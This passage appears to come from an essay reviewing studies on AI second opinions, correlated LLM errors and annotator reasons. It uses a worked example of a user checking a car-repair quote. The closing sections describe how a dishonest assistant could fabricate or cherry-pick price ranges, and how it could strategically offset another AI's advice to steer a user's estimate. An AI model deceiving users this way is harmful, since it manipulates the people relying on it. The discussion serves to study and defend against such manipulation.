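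Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and read only false passages, 18 gave it up. A single dissenting passage made people less willing to switch, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. Readers became more cautious but no better at telling which passage was false. Some said they had picked the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, though a false passage can easily be both.

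Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. But in their simulation, the estimated benefit of a second passage for comprehension grew as accuracy rose to 98%, which fits this advice poorly. At 98% accuracy, only about 4% of pairs would conflict, so conflict can't explain much of the benefit. The estimate rests largely on 18 people who read two correct passages and 18 who read one.

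### Second opinions

Later experiments with other kinds of advice found a similar trade-off. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI system's help. In two experiments with 944 people in total, some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. Those participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not clearly improve. The trade-off appeared whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to other people or to another AI.

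In a third experiment, 336 people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong answers than comparable people who never saw a second opinion, and they did not reject more right ones. This happened only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may also differ from others in ways the comparison did not account for. Still, the result fits the idea that a second opinion is most useful to someone who already has a doubt.

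In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people in Japan advice from one or more simple AI models, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. In two of the three tasks, participants were more accurate with three models than with one (about 74% compared with 71% for income, for example), but five models brought no clear improvement over one. The next table shows what participants did when they disagreed with most of the three models.

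| Task | Kept a right answer when the panel was unanimous | Kept a right answer when one adviser dissented | Accepted a correction from a unanimous panel | Accepted a correction when one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenter made people less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. When a panel of five split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate. Relying on a unanimous panel was partly sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often.

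An AI system can also show disagreement within its own advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw either the system's overall advice alone or that advice plus separate advice based on each type of data, with or without explanations. Showing both the separate advice and the explanations raised the share of cases in which people rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI from 61.8% to 66.9%. But the gain came from following correct advice more often, and people got no better at telling good advice from bad. They would have reached 75% by following the AI every time.

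### What agreement between models is worth

Agreement between LLMs is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between strangers, because LLMs are less independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

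Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 such questions correctly, and both get 12 of the questions wrong. Both are right on 72, and at the 60% rate they give the same wrong answer on about 7. When they agree, they are right about 91% of the time. If their errors were independent and random, the figure would be 98%. Agreement is still good evidence here, but the answers they agree on are wrong more than four times as often as a user who assumed the models were independent would expect.

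Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also share high-confidence errors, but its main comparison had only 12 shared errors, so the overlap could be due to chance.

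Agreement was a much better sign of a correct answer in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of trivia teams that could consult several AI systems. Teams that cited agreement between the systems as their reason for trusting an answer were right every time, while those that cited a system's confidence score were right 52% of the time. This is probably because trivia questions have so many possible wrong answers that two systems seldom give the same one by chance. Chance agreement is more likely on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers.

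Models can also agree because they share a bias. If garages wrote most of the web pages about repair prices, several honest chatbots might all give Clara the price garages prefer. Someone who wanted to mislead her could also create agreement on purpose. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that AI advisers are easy to copy, so one operator could surround a user with an "artificial majority".

Disagreement is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't always mean that an answer is wrong. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of leading models with similar overall scores gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions in one large test. Each question had one correct answer, so whenever two models disagreed, at least one was wrong. But when a chatbot recommends different headphones each time someone asks, all of the answers may be fine.

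Asking the same chatbot again can also understate how much answers vary. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had five chatbot configurations judge 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms twice a day for 30 days. For the presidential actions, a model's answers 25 days apart differed less from each other than from those of another company's model. The paper advises checking an important judgement with more than one chatbot and on more than one day, partly because companies can change the system behind a chatbot without telling users. The users interviewed for *LLMartini* (2025), a tool for comparing models, mostly wanted several models for creative work and thought one or two enough for factual questions. Using several models makes sense for collecting ideas, but these users compare least on factual questions, where a difference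 would most clearly reveal a mistake.

### Asking for the reasons

A person who sees several conflicting answers needs to know which are acceptable. Researchers preparing AI training data have the same problem when the people labelling it disagree. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by collecting the labellers' reasons as well as their labels.

Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or left it open. They could choose more than one label and wrote a reason for each, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons without names and judged whether each made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgements. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it. If at least one of them did, it counted as legitimate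 variation.

One pair of sentences is about the price of newspaper preprints. In the first, they "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and in the second, they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators thought the first sentence left the second open, because it gives only the lowest price. One thought it made the second true, apparently after reading cents as dollars, and one thought it made the second false, because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. On second reading, the annotators who had answered "true" and "false" rejected their own reasons, so only "left open" survived. But two of the other three annotators still accepted the argument for "false", so a vote among those three would have kept the mistake.

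This check reduced the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. The annotators rejected 129 of their own 878 labels (about 15%), but much of the disagreement remained. The proportions would differ in other data, since the researchers took the pairs from a collection in which people were known to disagree.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well various methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all the labels from most to least suspicious.

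| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Best method based on how a small model learned the labels | 24 |
| GPT-3.5, judging the reasons | 21 |
| GPT-4, judging the reasons | 46 |
| How few of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 35 |
| How few of the other annotators accepted the reasons | 47 |

Three trained people found more errors by judging reasons than a count of 100 people's answers revealed, which suggests that reasons contain information that a list of answers doesn't. But even the best methods were wrong about half the time. When GPT-4 or the other annotators wrongly suspected a label, the label nearly always belonged to a pair with several acceptable labels. They mistook legitimate variation for error, as a customer might by assuming that every unusual quote was a fraud.

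Unlike the annotators, a dishonest source won't admit that its answer was wrong. A garage that invented a charge will defend it however often it is asked. Clara would have to rely on the other half of the method and get somebody else to judge the garage's reason. She could ask a second garage whether a seized bolt would justify charging 40 euros more. Asking only for its price would give her another number, which may differ for good or bad reasons.

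The newer *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tries to make the method cheaper by having four LLMs write the reasons and then score them. Three of the four produced a reason for every possible label on every pair, so only the scores could separate good labels from bad. The models scored reasons too highly when they saw them one at a time. The larger Llama model gave its own reasons an average of 0.85 out of 1 this way, but only 0.65 when it saw them next to its reasons for the other labels. The 100 labels that EVADE's best version ranked as most suspicious included 31 errors, fewer than GPT-4 had found using reasons written by people.

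Zuo and colleagues also trained small models on the cleaned data. Removing labels the LLMs rejected made the small models better at predicting people's labels, while removing labels the annotators had disowned made them slightly worse. But neither method generally improved predictions of how widely people's answers varied, which someone would need to display a normal range.

Two other papers separate the sources of disagreement statistically. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the VariErr data to distinguish how hard an item is from lasting differences between annotators. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) first has people label a small sample to estimate how ambiguous a task is, then separates that ambiguity from errors specific to an LLM. The equivalent with garages would be to learn how much honest prices vary for one repair before judging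 any particular garage.

### A quote with its usual range

An assistant could give both a range and reasons in a short answer. Suppose Clara lives in a town like Anna's, where honest prices vary little, and asks about her quote.

> Your quote of 140 euros is higher than usual. About two thirds of garages in your town charge between 90 and 110 euros for this repair. A seized bolt can add about 40 euros, so you could ask the garage to show you whether there is one. You can check these figures by phoning the local consumer association, which publishes repair prices.

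Learning only the range would raise Clara's suspicion from 30% to 99%, because she would then know what Anna knows. But suppose one car in ten has a seized bolt, and an honest garage charges about 140 euros for those cars. An honest quote of 140 would be less rare, so the chance that the garage is misleading her would be about 34%. An answer that gave the range but left out seized bolts would make her almost certain of a fraud that probably didn't happen.

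At 34% suspicion, paying the second mechanic 15 euros is not quite worthwhile, but looking at the bolt is free. If the bolt turns easily, her suspicion should go back up to 99%. If it is stuck, her suspicion should fall to the 5% she started with, assuming that dishonest garages' quotes still centre on 140 euros. The sentence about the bolt excuses a high price, but it also gives her something she can check without knowing about prices.

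The figures have to reflect what honest garages charge, which a list of all garages' prices may not do. If half the garages in town padded their bills, 140 euros would fall within the usual range. A dishonest garage can also use a published range to see how much it can charge without standing out. In Anna's town, staying within the range would limit it to about 125 euros, which is still better for customers than 140.

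### When the assistant makes up the range

A dishonest assistant could use the same format to protect the garage just by writing that two thirds of garages charge between 60 and 140 euros, which is true in Ben's town but not in Clara's. If Clara believed it, her suspicion would fall to 8%, the same as Ben's. Even if she allowed a 10% chance that prices vary as little as in Anna's town, her suspicion would be only 11%. She would be worse off than if she had never asked, because the false range would replace her uncertainty about how much prices vary with a reason not to worry.

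The assistant might be able to mislead her using only real prices. It could quote a range that includes luxury cars or motorway garages, which would be accurate but wouldn't apply to her. It could also list more excuses for a high price, such as rust, a shortage of parts or an engine that is hard to work on. The LLMs in *EVADE* could argue for almost any label, and an assistant could probably do the same for almost any quote.

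Clara is unlikely to find out from experience, because she never learns what an honest garage would have charged. In the last conversations that Jones and colleagues ran without feedback, LLMs still changed the minds of 89% of participants who had been unsure of their answer and 44% of those who had been confident.

The user could ask a second AI system, but the first assistant may anticipate this. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who knows what another AI will say but not whether the user will ask it. The user's final estimate is a weighted average of her own guess and the advice she gets, and the adviser chooses a figure to move that average towards a target.

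Suppose Clara guesses that the repair should cost 100 euros, another AI would also say 100, and she averages the figures she has. A dishonest assistant wants her to believe that 140 is normal. If she never asks the other AI, the assistant should say 180, because the average of 100 and 180 is 140. If she always asks, it should say 220, because the average of 100, 100 and 220 is also 140. If she asks half the time, its best answer is about 192, which leaves her at 146 without a second opinion and 131 with one. In this model, asking the other AI occasionally gives her some protection, but asking gives her none if the assistant can fully predict it.

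A real user might well notice that 220 is far from 100 and stop trusting one of the two sources, a possibility the model leaves out. An honest adviser can also use the same calculation to offset another system's mistake. Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this in a forecasting game with 69 people, and it reduced their errors but didn't eliminate them. When getting the second AI's advice took an extra step, some players never tried and others tried but failed. Fewer users will see a range they have to look up than one included in the answer.

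As a compromise, separate software could insert the range into the answer, using data from a consumer association or regulator that earns nothing from the repair. The assistant could then explain the figures but not change them. It might still choose the wrong comparison, such as prices for a larger car, so the display should name the repair, the type of car, the town and the date in terms Clara can check against her bill. She should also be able to reach the source of the data without following the assistant's link, because an assistant that invents a range could also link to a fake page confirming it.
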